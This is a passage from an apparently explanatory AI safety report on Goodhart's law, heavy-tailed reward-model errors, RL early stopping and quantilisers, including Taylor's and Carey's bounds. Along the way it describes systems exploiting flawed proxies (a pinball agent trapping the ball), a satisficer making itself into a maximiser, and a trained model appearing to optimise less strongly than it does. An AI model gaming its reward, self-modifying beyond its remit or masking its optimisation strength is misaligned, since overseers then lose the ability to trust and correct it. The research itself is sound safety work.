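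Their second case is an example of the strong form. True value follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero. The error follows a power law overall and tends to be larger when the true value is smaller. Expected true value falls to zero as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of the usual pattern. But this proxy overrates bad options on average even before anyone selects, so its failure is less surprising than that of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's unbiased proxy.

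### Do real proxies have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score outputs. These were an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, which are more like what a reward model would score in practice.

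The Pythia model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the team also used an automated search, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which changes tokens to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. The chance that Llama would write this sequence is around 1 in 10⁵⁸². Even if a system produced it one per cent of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02. This differs sharply from the heavy-tailed case, where enormous scores are less rare.

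The evidence has several gaps:

- The team measured the tail of the score, not of the error. A light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error, but a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true value could in principle cancel out.
- A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000. Gui and colleagues make the general point that a flaw confined to a small fraction δ of the top scores stays almost invisible until N approaches 1/δ.
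- The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger method might find higher scores.
- Neither test examined whether the error depends on the true value.

The last gap may be the most important. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence probably made the gold score fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. Outputs chosen for their large errors may also have features that people dislike.

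Later work reports similar findings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had to construct heavy-tailed rewards for the controlled tests in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, because open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. Gui and colleagues examined reward models on outputs whose correctness could be checked, and found few cases where selecting harder lowered the true value, all of them in code generation.

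Heavy tails may be more common when a system changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already consumed. The proxy underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version was 56,539. The errors appeared heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users often produces such errors. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling.

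Rescaling a heavy-tailed score, such as by taking its logarithm, doesn't help a designer who picks the top scorer, because the ranking stays the same. Capping the score does change the choice, because all options above the cap tie and the designer must pick among them some other way. This limits how hard the designer selects, but it can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

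### A decline without any noise

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase its total reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward even when neither contains random error.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The achievable points form a solid with flat faces, because the agent has only so many steps to divide among its actions. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's total reward is how far its point lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with some angle between them.

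A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Let x be an agent's speed and y its care, both measured from a starting level of zero. The proxy is x, while the true reward is x + 2y. The agent has limited effort, so x + y cannot exceed 1. Care also cannot fall below −1.

| Point | Speed x | Care y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
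| Proxy at its maximum | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

At first the agent has effort to spare, and going faster improves both rewards. Once it reaches the effort limit, it can go faster only by taking less care, and the true reward falls. The same thing happened at the edge of Garrabrant's disc.

Any step straight towards a higher proxy reward also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again, so the risk grows as optimisation continues. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

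### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. At each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy reward by the distance the policy moves, and stops training when the result falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only the part of the vector that affects the comparison between policies.

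A low rate of gain means that the policy is moving at a wide angle to the proxy. Once that angle exceeds 90° − θ, some reward function within θ of the proxy is more than 90° from the direction of movement, so the next step would lower that reward, which could be the true one.

In the example, the angle between proxy and true reward is about 63 degrees, so the stopping threshold is sin 63°, or about 0.89. The proxy reward rises by 1 per unit of distance until effort runs out, and by 0.71 after that. Because 0.71 is below the threshold, the rule stops the agent at the effort limit, where the true reward is highest. If the true reward were x + y/2 instead, the angle would be about 27 degrees and the threshold about 0.45. The agent would then continue to the end, and the true reward would rise from 1 to 1.5.

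If θ is a correct upper limit, the true reward never falls during training. If the rate of gain also only decreases, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point has the best worst-case result of any point on the path, over all true rewards of a given size that the designer considers possible. The stopping rule prevented the true reward from falling in every experiment.

However, the method lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops as soon as the reward would fall under any one of the possible reward functions, even if it would still rise under most of the others. This makes it most suitable where avoiding a decline matters more than a high reward. The designer also has to know the angle θ, perhaps by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee is lost. In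 large environments, the frequencies that describe a policy are also hard to estimate.

For selection from a list, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest as a rough limit that the fraction selected should be no smaller than the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of the true value. A correlation of 0.99 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.14, so under this rule the designer should not select more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. They leave open whether the rule is robust, and one of their own examples suggests it is not. With a ratio of 1/256 and heavy-tailed true values, selecting harder became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

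Gui and colleagues instead collect options whose true value is known and plot average true value against score rank. Best-of-N can decline only if this curve turns down somewhere. They use half of the data to choose the N at which best-of-N performs best, then check that choice on the other half. The method needs no assumption about tails or independence, but it requires true values for a sample of options, and it gives no assurance for any N larger than the number of options sampled.

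## What is a quantiliser, and what does it guarantee?

A quantiliser limits how far a system can depart from a trusted base distribution γ. This limits the damage from errors in the proxy U, even errors that nobody has identified. The quantiliser relies on γ, whereas the methods for deciding when to stop optimising need information about the true value, such as a limit on the angle between proxy and true reward, or a sample of options whose true value is known.

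Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the idea at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market. Its goal doesn't mention market crashes, so a system that pursues the goal as hard as it can might cause one.

### How a quantiliser chooses

A quantiliser with parameter q, a number between 0 and 1, chooses an action in three steps:

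1. Rank the possible actions from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up the probabilities of the actions under γ, until the total reaches q.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. Even thousands of high-scoring actions that no human would take would together make up very little of the top q, because they have so little probability.

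Suppose for simplicity that the firm whose staff answer letters from customers uses only five kinds of reply. The proxy is a predicted customer satisfaction score, and q is 0.1.

| Reply | Probability under γ | Proxy U | Probability under the quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a payment the firm cannot make | 0.1% | 10 | 1% |
| Apology and refund | 4% | 8 | 40% |
| Apology and voucher | 16% | 6 | 59% |
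| Apology only | 50% | 4 | 0% |
| Form letter | 29.9% | 2 | 0% |

The promise and the refund together make up 4.1 per cent of γ, so the remaining 5.9 percentage points of the top 10 per cent come from the voucher replies. Dividing each share by 0.1 gives the probabilities in the last column.

The quantiliser chooses an action a with probability Q(a), which is γ(a)/q if the action ranks above the cut-off and zero if it ranks below. The action at the cut-off gets the remaining probability. If several actions tie there, they can share it in proportion to γ, as in the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

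*Quantilization*, an entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a designer who can draw samples from γ can easily build an approximate version. The system could draw 1,000 replies, score them all, keep the best 100 and send one of those at random. This takes much more computation when q is very small, because a q of one in a million requires millions of draws.

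### Between imitation and maximisation

With q = 1, the top slice is the whole of γ, so the quantiliser imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it selects the highest-scoring action that has non-zero probability under γ. An unrestricted maximiser could choose an action that has zero probability under γ.

MIRI's post calls the quantiliser a compromise between a human and a maximiser when γ describes human behaviour. In the letters example, the average proxy score is 3.89 for the staff, 6.84 for the quantiliser and 10 for a maximiser, which always sends the impossible promise. Suppose each such promise leads to a lawsuit that puts its true value 100 points below its score, while every other reply is worth exactly its score. The average true value is then 3.79 for the staff, 5.84 for the quantiliser and −90 for the maximiser.

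### The cost bound

The quantiliser did well in this example because it could make the impossible promise only ten times as often as the staff did. The same limit applies to every action. The *density ratio* of an action is how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under γ. For a quantiliser, this ratio is exactly 1/q above the cut-off and zero below it. At the cut-off it is at most 1/q, because the actions down to and including that one have a total probability of at least q under γ. So for every action

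Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. It could be the amount by which an action turns out worse than doing nothing. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its cost. Replacing each Q(a) by the larger number γ(a)/q can only increase this sum, so

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under γ.

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. If the base distribution γ produces some failure once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantiliser produces it at most once in ten thousand. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the failure is or whether the proxy rewards it.

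The same bound holds for the version that draws samples. Among 1,000 draws, an action appears 1,000 · γ(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the final choice. The action is therefore chosen with probability at most 10 · γ(a), just as for an exact quantiliser with q = 0.1. Sampling slightly lowers the expected proxy value, because the cut-off varies between batches of draws.

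The protection depends on how safe γ is. If the staff make a serious mistake in one letter out of ten, a 0.1-quantiliser might make it every time. The bound also doesn't guarantee that benefits will be preserved. If one employee's letters do some good that the proxy misses, the quantiliser may never write a similar letter.

### Why no other policy does better

Taylor also proved that the q-quantiliser has the highest expected proxy of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times that of γ for every cost function.

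The proof starts with a cost function that is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others. The expected cost is then the probability of taking a, so a policy P that meets the bound for this cost function must satisfy P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The same argument applies to every action, so a policy that meets the bound for every cost function cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. The cost bound and the limit on the density ratio are therefore equivalent.

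To maximise the expected proxy under these limits, the designer should give the top-ranked action as much probability as its limit allows, then do the same for the next, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens when the actions used have a total probability of q under γ, which is where a quantiliser stops. Any other policy gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its limit. Moving probability from the lower-ranked action to the higher-ranked one would raise the expected proxy, or leave it unchanged if their scores are equal.

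Best-of-10 sampling draws ten actions from γ and keeps the one with the highest score. Each draw has a γ(a) chance of producing action a, so no action becomes more than ten times as probable as under γ. Best-of-10 therefore offers the same protection as a 0.1-quantiliser. But if scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is about 0.91 for best-of-10 and 0.95 for the quantiliser.

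Skipping the very highest scores and sampling from, say, between the 85th and 95th percentiles gives no extra protection in the worst case. This band also contains a tenth of γ, so it allows the same tenfold increase in cost, and its average proxy score is lower. Skipping the top could still be worthwhile if the designer has reason to think that the errors are concentrated there, as they can be when errors are heavy-tailed. The theorem concerns designers who know nothing about the cost function except γ's average cost.

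### A proxy that is accurate on average

Taylor's second reading of the result connects it more directly to Goodhart's law. It treats the proxy U as an estimate of the true value V, and assumes that the average absolute difference between them is at most some number k when actions are drawn from γ. The error for an individual action can still be enormous if that action is rare under γ.

The designer chooses a policy P, and an imagined opponent then chooses the true values V to make the policy perform as badly as possible, while keeping the average error within k. Setting V above U would use up some of the allowed error and help the designer, so the opponent never does this.

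Lowering the true value of action a by one point uses γ(a) of the opponent's budget and costs the designer P(a) on average. The damage per unit of budget is therefore P(a)/γ(a), the density ratio. The opponent does best to spend everything on an action where this ratio is highest, and the designer can then count on

E[U] − k · (highest density ratio),

where E[U] is the expected proxy under the designer's policy. For any given highest ratio, the best policy is the one with the highest expected proxy, which is a quantiliser by the optimality proof. So a quantiliser with some value of q gives the best guarantee, and the best value depends on k and on how quickly the scores rise towards the top. If even this guarantee is below the value of doing nothing, the designer should not use the system at all.

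The lawsuit in the letters example is one of the opponent's best moves. If staff send a reply once in a thousand letters, overestimating it by 100 points adds only 0.1 points to the average error. The 0.1-quantiliser multiplies that by ten and loses one point, while a maximiser multiplies it by 1,000 and loses 100.

A designer who does not know which actions the proxy overrates may reasonably assume the worst case, even though few real proxies have errors chosen by an adversary. The resulting guarantee can be far more pessimistic than the likely outcome.

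In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) assume instead that only a limited number of the states an agent moves between show a false reward. Their agent first explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 states with observed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at most 100 of these rewards are corrupt. The threshold is one minus the square root of the corrupt fraction, which is 0.9 here. About 1,000 states pass, and at least 900 of them have a true reward of 0.9 or more. The quantiliser therefore gets at least 0.81 on average, even if the true reward is zero in every corrupt state. An agent that went to the state with the highest observed reward might get nothing. The quantiliser's loss approaches zero as the corrupt fraction does.

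### Carey's robust reward problem

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy's hidden errors can be treated as costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens when an action may also be better than its score. He divided the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer has written down, and an implicit reward I, which the designer has not. The explicit reward is the proxy, so

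V = U + I,

and I is the error X with its sign reversed.

A *robust reward problem* consists of the possible actions, the explicit reward, a set of implicit rewards the designer considers possible, and a distribution of human demonstrations, which serves as γ. The aim is to find the policy with the best guaranteed performance across all these implicit rewards.

No policy can guarantee anything if the implicit reward is unrestricted. Carey therefore requires the demonstrations to be *k-adequate*, which means that the average implicit reward under them is at least −k. A good teacher may leave things out of the instructions, but must then show them in the demonstrations. For example, the firm need not tell the system to avoid promises the firm cannot keep, as long as its staff seldom make them.

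If the implicit reward is never positive, then −I is a cost that averages at most k under γ. By the cost bound it averages at most k/q under the quantiliser, which gives

E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q.

In the letters example k is 0.1, so the guarantee with q = 0.1 is 6.84 − 1 = 5.84.

Carey extended this to implicit rewards that can be positive but never exceed some limit c. The amount by which I falls short of c is then a cost that is never negative, and it averages at most k + c under γ. Applying the cost bound to it gives

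E[V] ≥ E[U] − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q.

Each extra point of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by nine points when q = 0.1 and by 99 points when q = 0.01. A designer using a small q therefore needs to be confident that the proxy rarely underestimates an action's value.

For a fixed limit c, a quantiliser with a suitable q still has the best guarantee of any policy. Policies that sometimes take actions outside the demonstrations have no guarantee, because those actions could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the average under γ.

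The same problem affects some methods that combine imitation with optimisation. Suppose a system gives each action its proxy score plus a bonus for being common under γ, and takes the action with the highest total. In the letters example, if the bonus is the natural logarithm of each reply's probability, the system always chooses the refund. The staff send that reply in 4 per cent of cases, so it becomes 25 times as common, and the guarantee falls to 5.5.

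If the actions form a continuum, such as all possible steering angles, a single action usually has zero probability under γ, so always taking it can be arbitrarily harmful. Carey's criticism concerns methods that settle on one action, so it doesn't apply directly to the penalties developers commonly use for language models. Those penalties compare whole distributions of outputs and usually leave the system choosing at random.

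### When the proxy may underrate actions

The advantage of quantilising disappears if the implicit reward has no upper limit. Carey first considered implicit rewards that can be arbitrarily high but never fall below −c. A maximiser then guarantees the highest possible proxy score minus c, because the implicit reward can subtract at most c. Imitation guarantees the staff's average proxy score minus k.

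A quantiliser does worse than at least one of these. It never takes the actions below its cut-off, so the opponent can give one of them a huge hidden benefit. This benefit keeps the average implicit reward under γ above −k, so the opponent can set the implicit reward to −c for every action the quantiliser does take. The quantiliser then loses c, as a maximiser does, but starts from a lower proxy score.

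Carey proves that no policy can beat the larger of the two guarantees. As printed, his theorem is that no policy can beat either one, which cannot be right when the two differ, since the larger beats the smaller.

If the implicit reward is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of γ has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often. The opponent can assign a huge loss to the first action and balance it, under γ, with a huge benefit on the second. By making both large enough, the opponent can push the policy's expected true value as low as it likes.

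The table shows the guaranteed true value in the letters example, with k = 0.1 throughout. The maximiser chooses from the same five replies.

| Possible implicit reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantiliser | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | 3.79 | 5.84 | −90 |
| Never below −2, no upper limit | 3.79 | 4.84 | 8 |
| Never below −100, no upper limit | 3.79 | −93.16 | −90 |
| No limit in either direction | 3.79 | None | None |

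The −93.16 depends on a strange set of true values. For instance, every reply the quantiliser sends, and the plain apology, could be worth 100 points less than its score, while the form letter has a hidden benefit of about 234 points. Carey's condition allows this because it restricts only the net average, so large hidden benefits can offset large hidden losses.

Taylor's condition rules it out, because it limits the average size of the errors, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel. The overestimates alone are non-negative and average at most k under γ, so the bound E[U] − k/q holds even when some actions are much better than their scores. Carey's negative results apply to designers who know only that the errors roughly balance out.

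That distinction matters for ordinary noise. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the demonstrations would count as adequate by the net average even with k = 0. But the bound should use the average overestimate, which is about 0.4 when underestimates count as zero. A designer who tested the proxy on human actions and found it right on average would still need to measure how large its overestimates were.

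Hidden benefits can also be a practical problem. MIRI's post reports Taylor's finding that quantilisers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose that one in a hundred of the actions people normally take does hidden harm worth 1,000 points, and another one in a hundred does hidden good worth 1,000 points, so that human behaviour breaks even on average. A 0.1-quantiliser might choose the harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and the beneficial ones never, for an expected loss of 100 points. The overestimates under γ average 10 points here, so Taylor's bound holds but still allows this loss.

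### Handing the task to a maximiser

Quantilising resembles *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficing may only seem safer than maximising. A modest target doesn't require extreme measures, but an agent that can modify itself could reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which would do at least as well by the agent's own measure. This may be the simplest way to succeed if working out a good plan is hard and self-modification is easy.

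A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. The satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it is offered nine, and if it refuses those it gets ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would wait for the ten and so expects 9, which means the satisficer must become one before the toss. Another commenter pointed out that an agent without access to its own code might build a separate maximiser instead.

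According to MIRI's post, Taylor replies that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilise. A satisficer can take any action that meets its target, and building a maximiser would usually qualify. A quantiliser chooses among high-scoring actions in proportion to γ. Handing the task to a maximiser may have the highest score of all, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if it is rare under γ. If a person in the same position would hand the task to a powerful maximiser once in a million times, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so at most once in ten thousand.

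This reply applies the cost bound, so it covers only a single choice, and the bound keeps delegation rare only if the people γ is modelled on rarely delegate. An engineer with a hard scheduling problem may well pass it to optimisation software, and a quantiliser modelled on that engineer could do the same up to 1/q times as often.

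## Does quantilising reduce the regressional shortfall, and what does it cost?

Quantilising protects well against large errors that are rare under the base distribution γ, but much less against the ordinary noise that causes the regressional shortfall. Two small calculations show the difference.

### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose that true value V and error X are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution when actions come from γ. The score U = V + X then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The average score in the top fraction q is

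√2 · φ(z) / q,

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the level that a standard normal quantity exceeds with probability q. By the shrinkage formula, half of this average is true value and half is error.

| q | Mean score | Mean true value | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 0.01 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
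| 0.001 | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

A larger q reduces the shortfall, but it lowers true value by the same amount. The designer could instead halve every score, which would make the forecast accurate without losing any true value. Here, the top scorer among 100 options has a true value of 1.77 on average, while a random pick from the ten highest scorers averages only about 1.2.

Demski and Garrabrant note that the Goodhart effects tend to appear one after another as optimisation increases, starting with the regressional effect. A system that optimises gently enough to avoid the others will therefore still show a regressional shortfall.

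Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed quantilising, with q based on how reliable the proxy is, to "solve Goodhart's Curse". A commenter replied that this would only limit the damage, and Gillen agreed that it would still favour policies with upward errors "a little". But when errors vary as much as true values do, upward error makes up half of the score.

### When one rare action is a disaster

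Now suppose there is no noise. Score and true value are equal and follow a standard normal distribution, except that one action in a thousand under γ scores 10 but has a true value of −100. This action has the highest score, so it is always in the top slice, and the quantiliser picks it with probability 0.001/q.

| q | Chance of disaster | Mean score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.10 |
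| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.84 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.43 | −7.6 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | −100 |

Here a moderate quantiliser does far better than a maximiser and clearly better than imitation. But q has to stay well above the frequency of the disaster. At q = 0.05 the mean true value is only 0.03, and at q = 0.01 the quantiliser does much worse than the people it is modelled on.

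The disaster's score is 110 points too high, so the average overestimate under γ is 0.11 and the shortfall is 0.11/q. This is the largest shortfall that the cost bound allows, because the disaster is the only action with a scoring error and the quantiliser multiplies its probability by the maximum factor, 1/q. With normal noise, the average overestimate is about 0.4, so at q = 0.1 the bound allows a shortfall of 4.0, but the actual shortfall is 1.24.

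Quantilising therefore limits the harm from errors that are large but rare under γ, wherever they occur, and can do so even when the error depends on the true value. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger. Every option has a negative true value, and the losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Even if a 0.01-quantiliser picked only from the worst hundredth of options, its average loss would be 1 + ln 100, or about 5.6. The average loss can grow without limit only if q keeps shrinking.

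### When the noise is heavy-tailed

With independent heavy-tailed noise, selection never does worse on average than picking at random, as with normal noise. But there is a best value of q, as in the rare disaster example, and selecting harder than that reduces true value.

Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every error is at least 0.1, and the chance that an error exceeds a larger number x is (0.1/x)³. The correlation between score and true value is 0.96, so the proxy looks excellent.

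| q | Mean true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.61 |

The best q is about 0.08. For any threshold t above 1.1, the average true value of the accepted actions is t/(2t − 1), which falls towards 0.5 as t rises. A quantiliser with a moderate q keeps most of the benefit that a maximiser would lose. A much smaller q would seem better to a designer who assumed normal noise with the same variance.

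### How small should q be?

A designer can choose q by first deciding how much cost to accept. The cost bound then implies that q should be at least the cost under γ divided by that amount. For example, if a disaster happens once in 1,000 choices under γ and the designer will accept one in 200, q should be at least 0.2. Gillen objects that designers usually know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much.

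Gillen's alternative is a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on the proxy's average error for new actions drawn from γ. The designer can get one by testing the proxy on actions that weren't used to build it, then adding a margin for sampling error. Gillen acknowledges that Taylor had already shown how to derive q from a limit on the proxy's average error.

If the designer in the disaster example knows only that the average overestimate is at most 0.11, the quantiliser guarantees a mean true value of at least E[U] − 0.11/q. The designer can calculate this for each q without knowing which action is overrated. Increasing q raises the guarantee as long as the next-ranked actions score above it, so the guarantee is highest when the score at the cut-off equals it. This gives a q of about 0.19 and a guarantee of about 0.90, which equals the actual mean true value because this example is the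 worst case.

The same method is too cautious for normal noise because it protects against a concentrated error that is not present. With an average overestimate of 0.4, the best guarantee is 0.37, at a q of about 0.4. The mean true value at that q is 0.68, compared with 1.88 at q = 0.01.

A loose bound has a similar effect. Gillen cites a program for recognising handwritten digits that had an error rate of about 1.8 per cent, while the theoretical bound was about 16 per cent. If the designer in the disaster example used a limit of 1.1 instead of 0.11, a q of about 0.85 would give the best guarantee. The system would then do little more than imitate γ, and its mean true value would drop from 0.90 to 0.16.

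Rare errors also make it hard to get a tight bound. A test of 1,000 actions from γ has a 37 per cent chance of missing the disaster. If the designer tests 3,000 and finds no serious error, they can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur no more than about once in a thousand actions. Even then, bounding the average error requires knowing how bad a single error could be. Someone also has to judge the true value of each tested action, and Gillen counts this among the main unsolved problems because people can evaluate only some outcomes.

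El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough limit on how narrowly to select can be applied without a worst-case calculation, but it is very restrictive. Selecting the top 1% (q = 0.01) would require a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and true value, and a correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting no more narrowly than the top half. With the normal noise described above, the limit would rule out any selection, even though selecting harder always helps in that case.

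In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) list quantilising among existing defences against systems that exploit flaws in their reward. They object that it is hard to judge what level of performance is "good enough" and to set the right base distribution. The calculations above support the first objection, because the best q depends on the kind of error. It is about 0.19 for the rare disaster and 0.08 for the heavy-tailed noise, while for normal noise the mean true value keeps rising as q falls. To choose q well, the designer needs to know something about the errors, and quantilising was meant to reduce the need for such knowledge. A bound on the average error supplies some of it, but relying on the bound makes the choice of q more cautious.

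### When to leave out the highest scores as well

A designer who suspects that the worst errors are near the top could exclude the top 1 per cent of γ and sample from the next 9 per cent. In the disaster example, this raises the mean true value from 0.74, for a 0.1-quantiliser, to 1.67. With normal noise, the mean falls from 1.24 to 1.17, because the excluded actions were the best ones. With the heavy-tailed noise above, it rises by only about 0.01. Excluding the top therefore sacrifices little true value in these examples, but it protects against the worst errors only if they are in the excluded slice. A disaster that scored 2 instead of 10 would be in the sampled slice, and the quantiliser would pick it slightly more often than before.

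In Gillen's formal model, the designer has a probability distribution over the possible true values of each policy, and a limit on how poorly that distribution predicts them on average under γ. The method finds the policy mix with the best worst-case value within that limit. The solution is often an ordinary quantiliser, but sometimes it leaves out the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy. In the discussion below the post, Gillen and a commenter worked out that the solution takes the top slice of γ ranked by a cautious estimate of value, which can be low for an action with a high but very uncertain score.

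A designer who knows the distributions of true value and error does not need to randomise. The *AISC team report* (2023), by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, calculated the expected true value for each possible score under several kinds of error. In one example, the error was normally distributed, but its standard deviation varied from action to action and the designer could not observe it. Expected true value was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards the average at very high ones. The best policy was to choose an action with the moderate score that had the highest expected true value.

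In another example, the team mixed three heavy-tailed sources of error with different averages. The expected true value then rose and fell several times as the score increased, so excluding only the top scores would not have removed all the bad regions.

But these calculations depend on the assumed distributions. If the designer's beliefs about the errors are wrong, the corrected score is also a proxy, and Goodhart's law applies again when it is maximised. The team considered quantilisers and similar methods to handle such mistakes, but had not finished testing whether they do better than maximising the corrected score.

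### Quantilisers in three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilisers of several strengths in three modified computer games, each with a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to keep moving forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
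- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true value subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

The quantilisers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring recorded human games. Carey compared them with an imitator trained on all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy.

In all three games, the maximiser got a high proxy score and a low true score. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot fell on its face, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers got a higher true score than the maximiser in every game, including the two in which they had no theoretical guarantee.

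The quantilisers did less well against plain imitation. Only the 0.01-quantiliser in Hopper was substantially better than the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilisers were somewhat worse, even though Video Pinball was the one game where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's summary that quantilising outperformed the alternatives on these tasks therefore overstates the results.

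Part of the reason may be a lack of data. Carey had 3,835 recorded runs of Hopper but only 901 of Mountain Car and 380 of Video Pinball. The top 1 per cent of the pinball games is only about four games. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, while a trained one approximates the top slice of a distribution known only through samples. The results show that quantilising can prevent a proxy from being badly exploited, but they are weak evidence that it improves on human behaviour.

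### The cost in samples

A quantiliser that knows its cut-off score can draw actions from γ until one passes. Each draw passes with probability q, so the system has to generate and score 1/q actions on average. With normal noise, going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 requires ten times as many draws and adds 0.64 to the mean true value. Going from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 requires another tenfold increase and adds 0.50.

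Training could avoid most of this work at the time of use. Gillen suggests starting with a model that imitates γ and training it to produce actions above the cut-off, with a penalty for other departures from γ. In theory, the best solution to this training problem is an exact quantiliser, but a small inaccuracy in the trained model could make a rare action much more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, which would break the guarantee. Gillen also warns that the model might learn to appear to optimise less strongly than it does. A researcher replying to a reader of a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

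### The cost in performance

The limit on the density ratio applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If people solve a problem in one attempt in a hundred, and the proxy reliably scores successes above failures, a 0.01-quantiliser will solve it every time. If they solve it in one attempt in a million, the same quantiliser will succeed only once in ten thousand attempts. To succeed every time, it would need a q of one in a million, which would also allow any failure to become up to a million times as common as it is under γ.

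Gillen offers a rough intuition that a 0.001-quantiliser based on human behaviour is about as capable as the best person in a thousand, but warns readers not to trust it too far. Such a system could be very useful for tasks that skilled people already do well. It is much less clear that it could find the first cure for a disease, because people almost never do that.

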